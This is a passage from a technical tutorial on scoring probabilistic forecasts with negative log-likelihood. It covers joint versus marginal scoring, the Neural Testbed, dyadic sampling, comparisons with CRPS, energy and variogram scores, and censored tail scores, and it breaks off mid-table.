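There is a good case for keeping an infinite score. A forecast of zero means that an outcome cannot happen, and a gambler who bet in proportion to it would lose everything the first time the outcome occurred. The divergence from the true distribution is infinite, and capping the score makes it improper. Dropping the worst-scoring outcomes is no better, because a forecast that is too narrow, such as C, can then score better than the true distribution.

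The case against an infinite penalty is that a single outcome can make the average infinite, whatever the scores on thousands of others. If three methods all have infinite averages, the log score cannot rank them, even if one is nearly perfect and another useless. Many users also have limited losses, so a forecast that fails once in a thousand days may still serve them well.

How to handle a zero density should depend on its source. When a method outputs a full density and sets part of it to zero, the infinite score is a correct finding about that method. The researcher should report it along with the share of outcomes affected and the average excess on the rest. That average isn't a proper score, so it shouldn't determine the ranking. When the zero comes from converting a finite number of draws to a density, or from a missing tail rule, the researcher should use a better conversion, such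 as the average over parameter draws or the mixture with a broad density.

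## Scoring outcomes one at a time and jointly

The average NLL has so far scored each test outcome separately, but many users need forecasts of several outcomes together. A reservoir manager, for example, cares about a week's total rainfall, and two forecasts with the same distribution for each day can have very different distributions for the total.

A marginal prediction is a distribution for one outcome. A joint prediction gives a probability or density to every combination of several outcomes, and its NLL for a group of k outcomes is

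joint NLL = −ln q(y₁, y₂, …, yₖ).

This notation leaves out the inputs x, which the forecast may still use.

### The chain rule

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this repeatedly to k outcomes and taking logs gives

joint NLL = −ln q(y₁) − ln q(y₂ | y₁) − … − ln q(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

The joint score is a sum of one-step-ahead scores, where each forecast is conditioned on the outcomes before it. Averaging the NLL of single outcomes leaves out this conditioning. The two calculations are guaranteed to agree only if the outcomes are independent under the forecast.

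Suppose Y₁ and Y₂ are jointly normal, each N(0, 1), with a correlation of 0.8, and the forecast distribution is N(0, 1) for each but with the two independent. Given Y₁ = y₁, the true distribution of Y₂ is N(0.8y₁, 0.36), which has a standard deviation of 0.6.

| | First outcome | Second outcome alone | Second outcome given the first | Joint NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0.908 | 2.327 |
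| Independent forecast | 1.419 | 1.419 | 1.419 | 2.838 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Both marginal gaps are zero, but the joint gap is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.511 nats. The error matters to anyone who needs the total, because the forecast gives a 1.7% chance that Y₁ + Y₂ exceeds 3 and the true chance is 5.7%. The sum and the difference of the two outcomes are independent under both distributions, so their gaps add up exactly to the joint gap. The forecast understates the spread of the sum, which contributes 0.106 nats, and overstates the spread of the difference, which contributes 0.405.

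A true joint distribution gives the same total log-likelihood whatever order the researcher scores the outcomes in. But some neural networks output a distribution for only one outcome at a time, so researchers build the joint density by feeding each outcome back in as extra training data. Hassan, Loka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* that the result then depends on the order, so they average the densities over several orders.

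### Independent outcomes can need a dependent forecast

Joint scoring matters even when the simulator draws every outcome independently, because the forecaster doesn't know the simulator's parameters. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one fair and the other equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. For a single flip, the right forecast for both coins is 50:50. For two flips, the right forecast gives 25% to each combination for the fair coin, but 50% to two heads and 50% to two tails for the other.

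Someone who wants as many heads as possible in 100 flips should flip the biased coin once, keep flipping it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. This yields about 75 heads on average, compared with 50 for someone who ignores the first result. Marginal predictions alone are not enough to find this plan, because they are identical for the two coins.

On one flip of the biased coin, any 50:50 forecast has an excess of 0.693 nats over the truth. Over ten flips scored jointly, a forecast that treats the flips as independent has an excess of 6.93 nats, while the correct joint forecast still has an excess of 0.693 nats, because the first flip determines the other nine.

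The unknown-mean example is a milder case. With ten training observations and μ drawn from N(0, 1), the Bayesian joint forecast of k new observations has an expected excess of ½ ln(1 + k/11).

| New observations | Sum of excesses, scored singly | Joint excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0435 | 0.0435 |
| 10 | 0.435 | 0.323 |
| 100 | 4.35 | 1.16 |

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, prove the general result that, for a model that has learned the true process, the difference between the two columns is a sum of mutual informations, one for each new outcome. Each measures how much the earlier new outcomes help to predict the next one. The difference shrinks as training data accumulate, because less remains to learn.

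### The Neural Testbed

In 2021 Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to measure this ability in neural-network classifiers. The simulator draws a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units that maps two-dimensional inputs to probabilities for two classes. It draws inputs from a standard normal distribution and labels from the network's probabilities for those inputs. The problems cover three levels of label noise and training sets of 1 to 1,000 points.

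The benchmark scores one label at a time (order 1) and ten labels jointly (order 10). For the joint score, it draws 1,000 networks from a method's approximate posterior, multiplies the ten label probabilities within each network, and averages the 1,000 products. Averaging the probabilities before multiplying them would treat the labels as independent. The reference is the random network that generated the labels.

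| Method | KL, order 1 | KL, order 10 | Order 10, per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 | 0.137 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.128 | 1.356 | 0.136 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 | 0.135 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 | 0.138 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 | 0.111 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 | 0.102 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 | 0.095 |

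Dropout switches off random units at prediction time. Bayes by backprop learns a distribution for every weight. A hypermodel is a network that generates another network's weights from a random input. Stochastic-gradient MCMC adds noise to the training steps so that the weights it visits approximate draws from the posterior.

The methods are almost tied at order 1. At order 10, ordinary ensembles and dropout score no better than a single network, although researchers widely use both to estimate uncertainty. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its expected joint KL is ten times its marginal KL, or 1.29. The measured value is 1.367, and the difference is probably sampling noise.

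Prior functions are fixed, untrained random networks, one added to each member of the ensemble. Training corrects for them near the data, but elsewhere they keep the members different from one another. Without them, the members have similar class boundaries even where there is no training data. The gain from adding them is largest with few training points and grows with the number of labels scored jointly.

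Part of the gain, though, comes from information the plain ensemble could not use, because Osband and colleagues drew the prior functions from the same process that generated the test problems. They also could not compute the exact Bayesian reference, so it is unknown how much of the best method's 0.947 is avoidable.

They then tested whether the joint score predicts good decisions. They used a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. There were 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, and a random network set each action's chance of a reward. At each of 50,000 steps, the learner drew one network from a method's approximate posterior and took the action with the highest predicted chance of a reward under that network, a strategy called Thompson sampling. Regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action, was highly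 correlated with a method's KL at order 10 but not significantly with its KL at order 1. The correlation was computed from only six methods, since stochastic-gradient MCMC was too slow to include.

Finally, they changed the generating networks, trying seven activation functions and hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint scores stayed highly correlated across generators. Their marginal scores were sometimes negatively correlated when the generators differed a lot, which is unsurprising when the methods are nearly tied. All of these generators were small random networks, so the check provides little evidence about other kinds of process.

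### Dyadic sampling

Joint scores on random test inputs stop distinguishing between methods as the number of input dimensions grows. Osband, Wen and colleagues explain why in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), using a bag of coins, each with its own probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who independently predicts 50:50 for every flip gives the right probability for any single flip but never learns from earlier flips of the same coin.

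Suppose the bag holds 1,000 coins and the test consists of ten flips of randomly chosen coins. Only about 4% of tests flip the same coin more than once, and in the rest no flip helps predict another. The independent forecaster's expected joint excess is 1.931 nats, and the best possible forecaster's is 1.929. The same happens with high-dimensional inputs, because random points are rarely close enough for one outcome to help predict another. Each term in the chain rule is then almost equal to the marginal score, so the joint score adds almost nothing.

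The 2022 remedy, dyadic sampling, draws two random inputs and fills the group of ten by choosing between them at random. In the bag of coins, this lowers the best forecaster's expected excess to 1.17 nats and leaves the independent forecaster's at 1.93. Two inputs are needed because, with only one, a forecaster who believed that all coins shared one unknown probability would get a perfect score despite being badly wrong about how different coins relate.

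In a logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even joint predictions of 10,000 random outcomes were not enough for the correct forecaster's KL to fall to half that of a forecaster who always predicted 50:50. With dyadic sampling, ten outcomes were enough to separate the two. On a 100-dimensional version of the Neural Testbed, scoring random groups of ten led to the same conclusions as scoring single outcomes. Scoring dyadic groups showed large differences between methods, which ranked in roughly the same order as in the original two-dimensional results. Methods' dyadic scores on the testbed correlated at 0.94 with their scores on ten real datasets.

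The groups are artificial, so a dyadic score does not estimate the KL divergence for groups of inputs that a user will meet. Osband and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecaster can do well on pairs of inputs and badly on larger random groups. In real data, each input has only one recorded label, which the procedure repeats, so the test leaves out label noise. A simulator avoids this by drawing a new label each time. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) extends the procedure to more inputs and larger groups without extra computation.

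### Evidence from 2025

Later experiments support the main finding. Mittal and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated data and compared Thompson sampling based on one-step forecasts with Thompson sampling based on long simulated sequences. In a bandit with two actions, using long sequences reduced regret by up to 60%. In choosing which data points to label, it reached the same accuracy with just over a tenth as many labels. One-step forecasts probably do worse because they mix uncertainty about the average reward with noise in each reward. The noise does not shrink with more data, so a learner that samples from the mixture keeps trying the worse action.

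Hassan and colleagues scored the same trained network both ways on functions drawn from Gaussian processes. Its average log density was 2.22 when it treated 16 outcomes as independent and 2.57 when it conditioned each outcome on the earlier ones. A different network that output a joint normal distribution directly scored 0.80, so joint forecasts do not always score higher than independent ones.

*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) applies joint scores to hospital records after biasing which patients enter the training set. Ensembles and dropout did well without the bias but much worse when it was large. For ensembles with prior functions, a smaller prior function improved the joint score on patients like those in training but worsened it on other patients. When a researcher tunes a method on joint scores from one input distribution, the ranking may therefore not hold on another.

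### When to score jointly

A joint score is worth computing when a decision depends on several outcomes together or when the forecaster will learn between decisions. Examples include decisions that depend on the chance that a total passes a limit or on the path of a price, and choosing which batch of molecules to test (*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, 2025) or which examples to label. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) matched a language model's baseline accuracy with half the labels by favouring examples on which the model's uncertainty looked reducible.

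In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove two theorems that support this advice. For some decision problems, a forecast with a small marginal log loss leads to choices no better than random guessing, but a small joint log loss guarantees nearly optimal choices in every decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, if the joint forecast has a KL divergence of K from the correct one, the expected reward is at most √(2K) below the best possible. This bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 0.2.

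Comparing two scientific models also requires a joint score. Hassan and colleagues estimated how much better one model of human perception explained 400 experimental trials than another did. The typical error in this estimate was 36 nats when they scored the trials independently and 2.4 nats when they scored them one step ahead. Yet the two approaches had nearly the same average log density when predicting 16 outcomes (−2.77 and −2.76).

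Scoring outcomes one at a time is enough when each decision depends on one outcome and nobody updates the forecast in between. It is also enough for the expected value of a total, which is the sum of the individual expected values even when the outcomes are dependent. With plenty of training data and little dependence between outcomes, the one-at-a-time and joint scores are nearly equal. In Hassan and colleagues' test on a bike-sharing dataset, conditioning on earlier outcomes raised the average log density from 0.84 to 1.43 with 16 training rows, but with 1,024 rows it was 2.54 either way.

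### Reporting per dimension

A joint NLL grows with the number of outcomes, so researchers often divide it by that number and report nats per dimension. The independent forecast of the correlated pair has a joint gap of 0.255 nats per dimension but an average marginal gap of zero. Researchers should label which of the two a results table contains.

The forecast and the true distribution need to be scored the same way, either jointly or one outcome at a time. The true joint distribution of the pair has an NLL of 1.164 per dimension, while the floor for single outcomes is 1.419. A researcher who subtracted the single-outcome floor from a perfect joint forecast's score would get −0.255 and might suspect that test data had leaked.

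Scores per dimension are comparable only between groups of the same size. In the unknown-mean example, the Bayesian forecast's excess per observation falls from 0.0435 for one observation to 0.0323 for ten and 0.0116 for a hundred, although the forecaster starts with the same knowledge each time. Dividing by the number of dimensions can also make a large error look small, since a gap of 0.02 nats per dimension over 1,000 dimensions is 20 nats in total.

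As with replications, the standard error should come from the variation between whole groups. A test set of 500 vectors with 100 components each has 500 independent scores, not 50,000.

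## The log score beside other measures of forecast quality

Many published comparisons of forecasts leave out the log score, often because a method returns samples instead of a density. The measures used instead can rank two forecasts differently from the log score and from one another. In a simulation, the researcher can find out why by scoring the true distribution on every measure too.

### What each measure compares

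The squared error measures only the accuracy of the forecast's mean. Researchers usually report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error over the test set.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term of the CRPS is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. With that term alone, the best forecast would be a spike at the median, so the second term gives credit for spread. The score has the same unit as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes it as an integral of Brier scores. For each threshold, the forecast gives a probability that the outcome will fall at or below it, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of those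 probabilities over all thresholds.

Three scores for vectors of outcomes are common alternatives to the joint NLL.

- The energy score has the same formula as the CRPS, with the Euclidean distance between vectors in place of the absolute difference. It is strictly proper.
- The variogram score takes each pair of components, compares the actual value of |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ with the value the forecast expects, and adds up the squared differences. The power p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. A forecast that is too high by the same amount in every component ties with the truth.
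- The Dawid-Sebastiani score is ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ), where μ and Σ are the forecast's mean and covariance matrix. For a normal forecast it equals twice the NLL minus a constant. Two forecasts with the same mean and covariance always tie, whatever their shapes.

Many researchers also average the CRPS over the components, which ignores any dependence between them.

### Calibration is not enough

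A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often outcomes occur, so that its 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes. The usual check on a density forecast is to calculate, for each outcome, the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below it. If the forecast is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A forecast can pass this check without using x. If x follows N(0, 1) in the running example, y follows N(0, 2) over the whole test set, so a forecast of N(0, 2) for every x is perfectly calibrated but has an excess NLL of 0.347 nats.

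| Forecast | Outcomes inside its 90% interval | Excess NLL | Excess CRPS | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, N(x, 1) | 90.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N(0, 2), ignoring x | 90.0% | 0.347 | 0.234 | 1.00 |
| A, N(x + 0.2, 1) | 89.3% | 0.020 | 0.0113 | 0.04 |
| B, N(x, 1.2²) | 95.2% | 0.030 | 0.0051 | 0 |
| C, N(x, 0.8²) | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.0062 | 0 |

Choosing by interval coverage would select N(0, 2), which scores worst of the four wrong forecasts in every other column. A proper score measures calibration and sharpness (how concentrated a distribution is) together. Checking calibration is still useful for diagnosis, because the coverage of B (95.2%) and C (81.2%) shows that B is too wide and C too narrow, which their excess NLLs do not show.

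### How many outcomes each score needs

Propriety concerns the expected score, so it doesn't guarantee that a score will detect a flawed forecast on a test set of ordinary size. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured how often common scores do so when the true distribution is known. They built 19 kinds of error into forecasts of 16 to 4,096 variables. For each flawed forecast, they drew 1,000 outcomes from the true distribution and recorded the difference between the scores of the truth and the flawed forecast on each outcome. From these differences they calculated each score's power, the chance that an average over 30 outcomes would show the flawed forecast to be significantly worse at the 5% level.

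They set the size of every error so that the NLL had a power of 0.8. An error in the mean had to be 0.91 standard deviations if it affected one variable, but only 0.014 if it affected all 4,096. Both errors have a joint excess of 0.41 nats. The table gives each score's power at its best sample size, averaged over the numbers of variables. A score that carried no information about the error would have a power of 0.05.

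| Error in the forecast | NLL | CRPS | Energy | Variogram (VG) | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean, one variable | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Wrong mean, all variables | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Wrong spread, all variables | 0.80 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Skewness missed | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correlation missed, every pair | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
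| Correlation missed, separate pairs | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One peak forecast, two in truth | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two peaks forecast, one in truth | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The CRPS and the energy score detect wrong means about as well as the NLL does, but all the alternatives to the NLL are much worse at detecting wrong correlations, and all fail to detect a wrong number of peaks. Of these alternatives, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is best at detecting wrong correlations, probably because the simulated data in that test are normal, which makes the score almost the same as the NLL.

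With 4,096 variables, the forecast missed a correlation of only 0.0012 between each pair, but together these correlations made the variance of their sum about six times as large as the forecast implied. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the NLL on this kind of error.

The comparison favours the NLL because Marcotte and colleagues calculated it from the exact density of each forecast but the other scores from samples, and because they set the size of each error according to the NLL's performance. The NLL's lead is also expected, since Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test for deciding which of two fully specified distributions produced the data. The theorem does not quite cover the study's test, whose null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal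 expected scores, so the CRPS and energy score can slightly exceed the NLL's power of 0.8. The study also shows how large the NLL's lead can be. Sampling alone cannot explain a power of 0.09 against 0.80, since the averaged CRPS could not detect correlations even with unlimited samples.

When there were fewer forecast draws than variables, the power of the CRPS and energy score to detect a wrong mean fell below 0.2, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes to match the NLL. Published work usually uses far fewer. On five of six popular time-series datasets, researchers test on seven or fewer forecast windows, although one of those datasets has 5,790 time points.

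In a more realistic test, Marcotte and colleagues fitted a neural network to solar power data with 9,864 variables and treated its forecast as the true distribution. They then introduced errors into the forecast and calculated how much profit a manager of the power plants would lose by relying on it. Removing all dependence between the variables lowered profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores detected this error almost every time, but the CRPS had a power of 0.05, no better than chance. Adding a constant to every variable lowered profit by 5.1%. The CRPS detected this error, but the variogram score had a power of 0.05 and the energy score's power stayed below 0.2. The NLL detected both errors almost every time.

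### Two studies that disagree about the energy score

Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013 that the energy score is poor at detecting wrong correlations, because they change it by only a few per cent. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated Pinson and Tastu's simulation with two normal variables. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast's was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%.

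Ziel and Berk object that these percentages do not measure how well a score distinguishes between forecasts. They recommend dividing the average score difference by its standard error, as in the Diebold-Mariano test. By that measure, the energy score was almost as good as the Dawid-Sebastiani score. With a true correlation of 0 and 512 outcomes, the energy score's test statistic reached about 4 once the forecast's correlation was −0.5 or lower, or 0.4 or higher. For the Dawid-Sebastiani score, the thresholds were −0.4 and 0.4. The objection is sound because a score's distance from zero is unrelated to how much the score varies from one outcome to the next. A percentage change in NLL means little for the same reason.

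In their next experiment, Ziel and Berk tested six wrong forecasts with the same excess NLL. The truth is again two normal variables, now with a correlation of 0.707. Each forecast has a shifted mean, a wrong variance or a wrong correlation, with the size of the error chosen to give an excess of ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats. With 256 outcomes, the average test statistics ranged from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which here stands in for the log score, and from about 3 to 8 for the energy score. The energy score was therefore not equally sensitive to errors of equal size in nats, but it detected all six.

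In another example, someone showers every morning at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so electricity use peaks in exactly one of three hours. One wrong forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. The CRPS cannot separate this forecast from the truth because its distribution for each hour is correct, but it allows mornings with no shower or with three, and its joint excess NLL is about 0.8 nats. Another wrong forecast, a normal distribution with the true mean and covariance, ties with the truth under the Dawid-Sebastiani score. The energy score identified the truth against every rival from 32 outcomes, but this took 16,384 draws from each forecast, which may still have been too few for it to reach its full power in some comparisons.

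Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached the opposite conclusion using more realistic processes. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, treated each model in turn as the truth, and drew 5,000 outcomes from it for each date. They counted how often a wrong model scored better than the truth on a single outcome. When the truth was a model with changing volatilities and correlations, this happened 31–32% of the time under the variogram score with p = 0.5, 39–42% under the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and 50–54% under the variogram score with p = 2. They recommend p = 0.5 for most settings.

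The share of wins that Alexander and colleagues count ignores how large the wins and losses are, as they acknowledge. Forecast A, for example, gets a better log score than the truth on any outcome more than 0.1 above x, which is 46% of all outcomes, yet 400 paired outcomes are usually enough to rank it behind the truth. Their other main measure, a ratio of average scores, has the fault that Ziel and Berk describe. By that ratio the variogram score with p = 2 looks by far the best, at 78 against 1.2 for the energy score, but the high ratio comes from a few enormous scores, and the variogram score often ranks wrong models ahead of the truth.

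Ziel and Berk used the better measure, but Alexander and colleagues used processes closer to real financial data, so the dispute about the energy score remains open. Neither study tested the log score. When a method gives only samples, the results of Marcotte and colleagues suggest reporting the variogram score beside the CRPS or energy score, because each tends to detect errors in means or spreads that the other misses. None of the three scores reliably detects a wrong number of peaks.

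### Better log score, worse mean

Deshpande and colleagues show that the log score and the RMSE can easily disagree. They draw x uniformly between 0 and 25 and y from a Laplace distribution centred at x with variance 1, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. They fit two models to 100,000 pairs. The first has a normal shape and a centre that can match the truth. The second has the right Laplace shape, but its centre is a line that must cross the vertical axis at 0.45, so the fitted line is too high at small x and too low at large x.

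| Model | NLL | Excess NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.347 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Normal shape, right centre | 1.420 | 0.073 | 1.000 |
| Laplace shape, wrong centre | 1.389 | 0.042 | 1.025 |

The excess column shows each model's loss above the true entropy, 1 + ln √2 = 1.347 nats. The normal model's shape alone adds 0.073 nats, which more data would not remove. The error in the Laplace model's centre adds 0.042 nats. Both comparisons are already statistically clear on 395,000 test points, so a larger test set would not settle which model to use. The normal model is the better choice for someone who needs only the mean, and the Laplace model is probably better for someone who needs the chance of a large error.

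The log score can favor a model whose point predictions are much worse. In another of their examples, one model tracks a sine wave well but has its noise variance fixed at 1.6, when the true value is 0.1. A second model misses the wave almost entirely. The first has an RMSE of 0.355 and the second 0.737. The second still has the better log score because the first model's forecasts are far too wide.

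### When an approximation outscores the exact posterior

Researchers who cannot compute a Bayesian posterior exactly often compare approximations to it by held-out log-likelihood. Deshpande and colleagues constructed a case where this comparison picks the wrong approximation even though the model is correct. The simulator draws ten points around a line with slope −2 and intercept −1, and the model knows the noise level. They computed the exact posterior for the slope and intercept, along with several normal approximations with increasingly inflated variances. Two of the inflated approximations had significantly higher held-out log-likelihood than the exact posterior.

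An approximation can score better than the exact posterior because the test outcomes come from the true line. The log score therefore measures how far a forecast is from the true process, not how far the approximation is from the exact posterior. With ten points, the exact posterior was centred some way from the true line, so a more diffuse distribution put more probability near that line.

The choice of true line also matters. The prior gives the slope and intercept means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and only 2.5% of draws from it would be at least as unusual as (−2, −1). This is another case of the fixed-parameter problem, because no approximation could beat the exact posterior on average if the simulator drew a new line from the prior in each replication.

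When the model is wrong, the log score can favor a poor approximation to the posterior, and neither more data nor drawing new parameters would remove this conflict. Deshpande and colleagues also simulated 100 points whose noise variance rises with x, from about 1.7 at x = 0, and fitted a model that assumes a variance of 1 everywhere. The exact posterior's forecasts are too narrow, so an approximation that exaggerates the uncertainty about the line widens them and scores better. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07, while the approximation with the best test score gave −0.29 to 1.99. A researcher who trusted the score would have concluded that x might have no effect on y. If the aim is to approximate a posterior, the approximation should be compared with an exact posterior wherever one is available.

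### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

The risk manager who counted only the scores of outcomes below −2.6 ended up preferring a Student-t forecast to the true normal distribution. One line of algebra shows why this can happen with any such region A. Let a be the true probability of the region and b the probability that the forecast gives it. The expected excess over the truth is

a × KL(p_A ‖ q_A) + a ln(a/b),

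where p_A and q_A are the true and forecast densities inside the region, each rescaled to integrate to one. The first term is never negative, but the second is negative whenever the forecast exaggerates the region's probability. The best possible forecast under this score puts all its probability in the region. If the region has a true probability of 5%, that absurd forecast beats the truth by 0.15 nats per outcome.

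Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, repair the score with what they call the censored likelihood. For an outcome inside the region, the score is still −ln q(y). For an outcome outside it, the score is −ln(1 − b), the NLL of the statement that the outcome would fall outside. The expected excess becomes

a × KL(p_A ‖ q_A) + a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

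The last two terms together are the KL divergence for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome lands in the region, so the sum cannot be negative. It is zero only if the forecast is right everywhere inside the region. Outside the region, only the total probability affects the sum.

In the earlier example, the region below −2.6 has a probability of 0.0047 under the true normal distribution and 0.0101 under the Student-t forecast. The t forecast scores 0.0022 nats per outcome better than the truth under the restricted score, and 0.0032 worse under the censored likelihood. Diks and colleagues also propose a conditional likelihood, which keeps only the term a × KL(p_A ‖ q_A). It suits someone who cares only about the shape of the tail, since a forecast with the right shape but ten times the right tail probability would score the same as the true distribution. *Localizing strictly proper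 scoring rules* extends censoring to other scores, including the CRPS, and reports that censoring detected differences between forecasts very well in simulations compared with other ways of focusing on a region.

### When proper scores rank wrong forecasts differently

Every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first, but the order of the wrong forecasts depends on the score. In the table of forecasts above, A has the lowest excess NLL of the running example's three forecasts and the highest excess CRPS. For a small error of δ standard deviations, a shifted centre adds δ²/2 nats to the expected NLL and a wrong spread adds δ². The same errors add about 0.28δ² and 0.14δ² to the CRPS. The log score therefore penalises a wrong spread twice as heavily as an equal shift, while the CRPS penalises it half as heavily. Du also finds that the log score, the CRPS and two other strictly proper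 scores rank pairs of wrong forecasts differently when the truth is a standard normal distribution.

Patton (2019) shows in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all suitable scores rank forecasters the same way when the forecasters all use correct models, their parameters have no estimation error, and their information is nested, meaning that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking generally depends on the score.

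A simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five forecasters. Three issue the correct distribution given a little, a moderate amount or a lot of information, and the CRPS and log score both rank them higher the more information they have. The other two also have a lot of information but distort their forecasts, one towards pessimism and one towards optimism. Both scores rank these two behind the honest forecaster with the same information. The linear score, which is improper, gives the pessimist the best average of all five.

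Learned forecasts never meet Patton's conditions because they always contain estimation error. A researcher comparing neural networks should therefore expect excess NLL and the CRPS to rank some pairs differently, even when both are calculated correctly.

Some targets are exceptions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) studies forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as the parts of a budget, and finds a kind of average for which all suitable losses give the same ranking when there are three or more shares. But the researcher must first decide that this average is the right thing to forecast, and that cannot be determined from the data.

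### Letting the decision choose the score

One response to these reversals is to choose the score based on what the forecast is for. Suppose a shopkeeper must order stock before knowing demand, and demand follows the running example. If a missing unit costs as much as an unsold one, the best order is the median of demand. If a missing unit costs 19 times as much, the best order is the 95% quantile. The table gives the expected extra cost of ordering from each forecast instead of the true distribution, scaled so that the costs of one missing unit and one unsold unit add up to one.

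| Forecast | Shortage and surplus equally costly | Shortage 19 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0080 | 0.0018 |
| B | 0 | 0.0047 |
| C | 0 | 0.0067 |

A is the worst forecast for the first shopkeeper and the best for the second, so the second would have done well to follow the log score. The excess CRPS is twice the average of this extra cost over all quantiles from 0 to 1, which makes it a natural summary for a group of shopkeepers with widely varying costs. *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2022) designs a score for users who care more about errors in one direction.

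Several writers on forecasting hold that the score should fit the purpose of the forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, warns that point forecasts can lead to badly misguided conclusions unless the score matches the task, and says that forecasters should know either the score or the quantity they are to report. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) assumes that forecasters pick the method that does best on a score for the feature they care about. Deshpande and colleagues ask researchers to commit to a goal and choose a measure that fits it.

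Someone who develops a general forecasting method rarely knows what decisions its users will face. The log score is a good choice in this case because, by Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence limits the loss in every decision whose rewards lie in a fixed range. A small excess CRPS does not guarantee this. For example, a forecast made of very narrow spikes 0.01 apart could have an excess CRPS of almost zero while giving no density to nearly every possible outcome, and a gambler could exploit that.

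The guarantee does not hold when the stakes are unbounded. Suppose a forecast puts 99.9% of its weight on the true distribution, N(0, 1), and 0.1% on a normal distribution centred at one million. Its excess NLL is only about 0.001 nats, but its mean is 1,000, while the true mean is 0. A buyer who paid the forecast's expected value would lose 1,000 on average. The squared error of the forecast's mean would reveal the problem.

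A simulation study can report several measures with little extra work, since the test outcomes and the true distribution are already available. But a researcher who can choose among them afterwards may be tempted to lead with whichever favours the new method. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends fixing the score before looking at the data and telling the competing forecasters what it is. If the consequences of errors are known, the score should reflect them.

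## Results of simulation comparisons of learned distributions

Researchers who compare learned distributions when the true distribution is known seldom report excess NLL. The Neural Testbed and Riu's benchmark estimate KL divergences from the truth, but most other comparisons use a different distance, and some of these distances rank the same forecasts differently.

### Distances that replace the KL divergence

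The Hellinger distance is √(1 − ∫√(pq) dy), which is 0 for identical densities and 1 for densities that do not overlap. The total variation distance is half the area between the two density curves, and equals the largest error in the forecast probability of any event. The integrated squared error is ∫(p − q)² dy. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When the outcome is a single number, this is the average gap between their quantiles. The table gives all of them for the three forecasts in the running example.

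| Forecast | KL divergence | Hellinger | Total variation | Integrated squared error | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, centre 0.2 too high | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.0056 | 0.200 |
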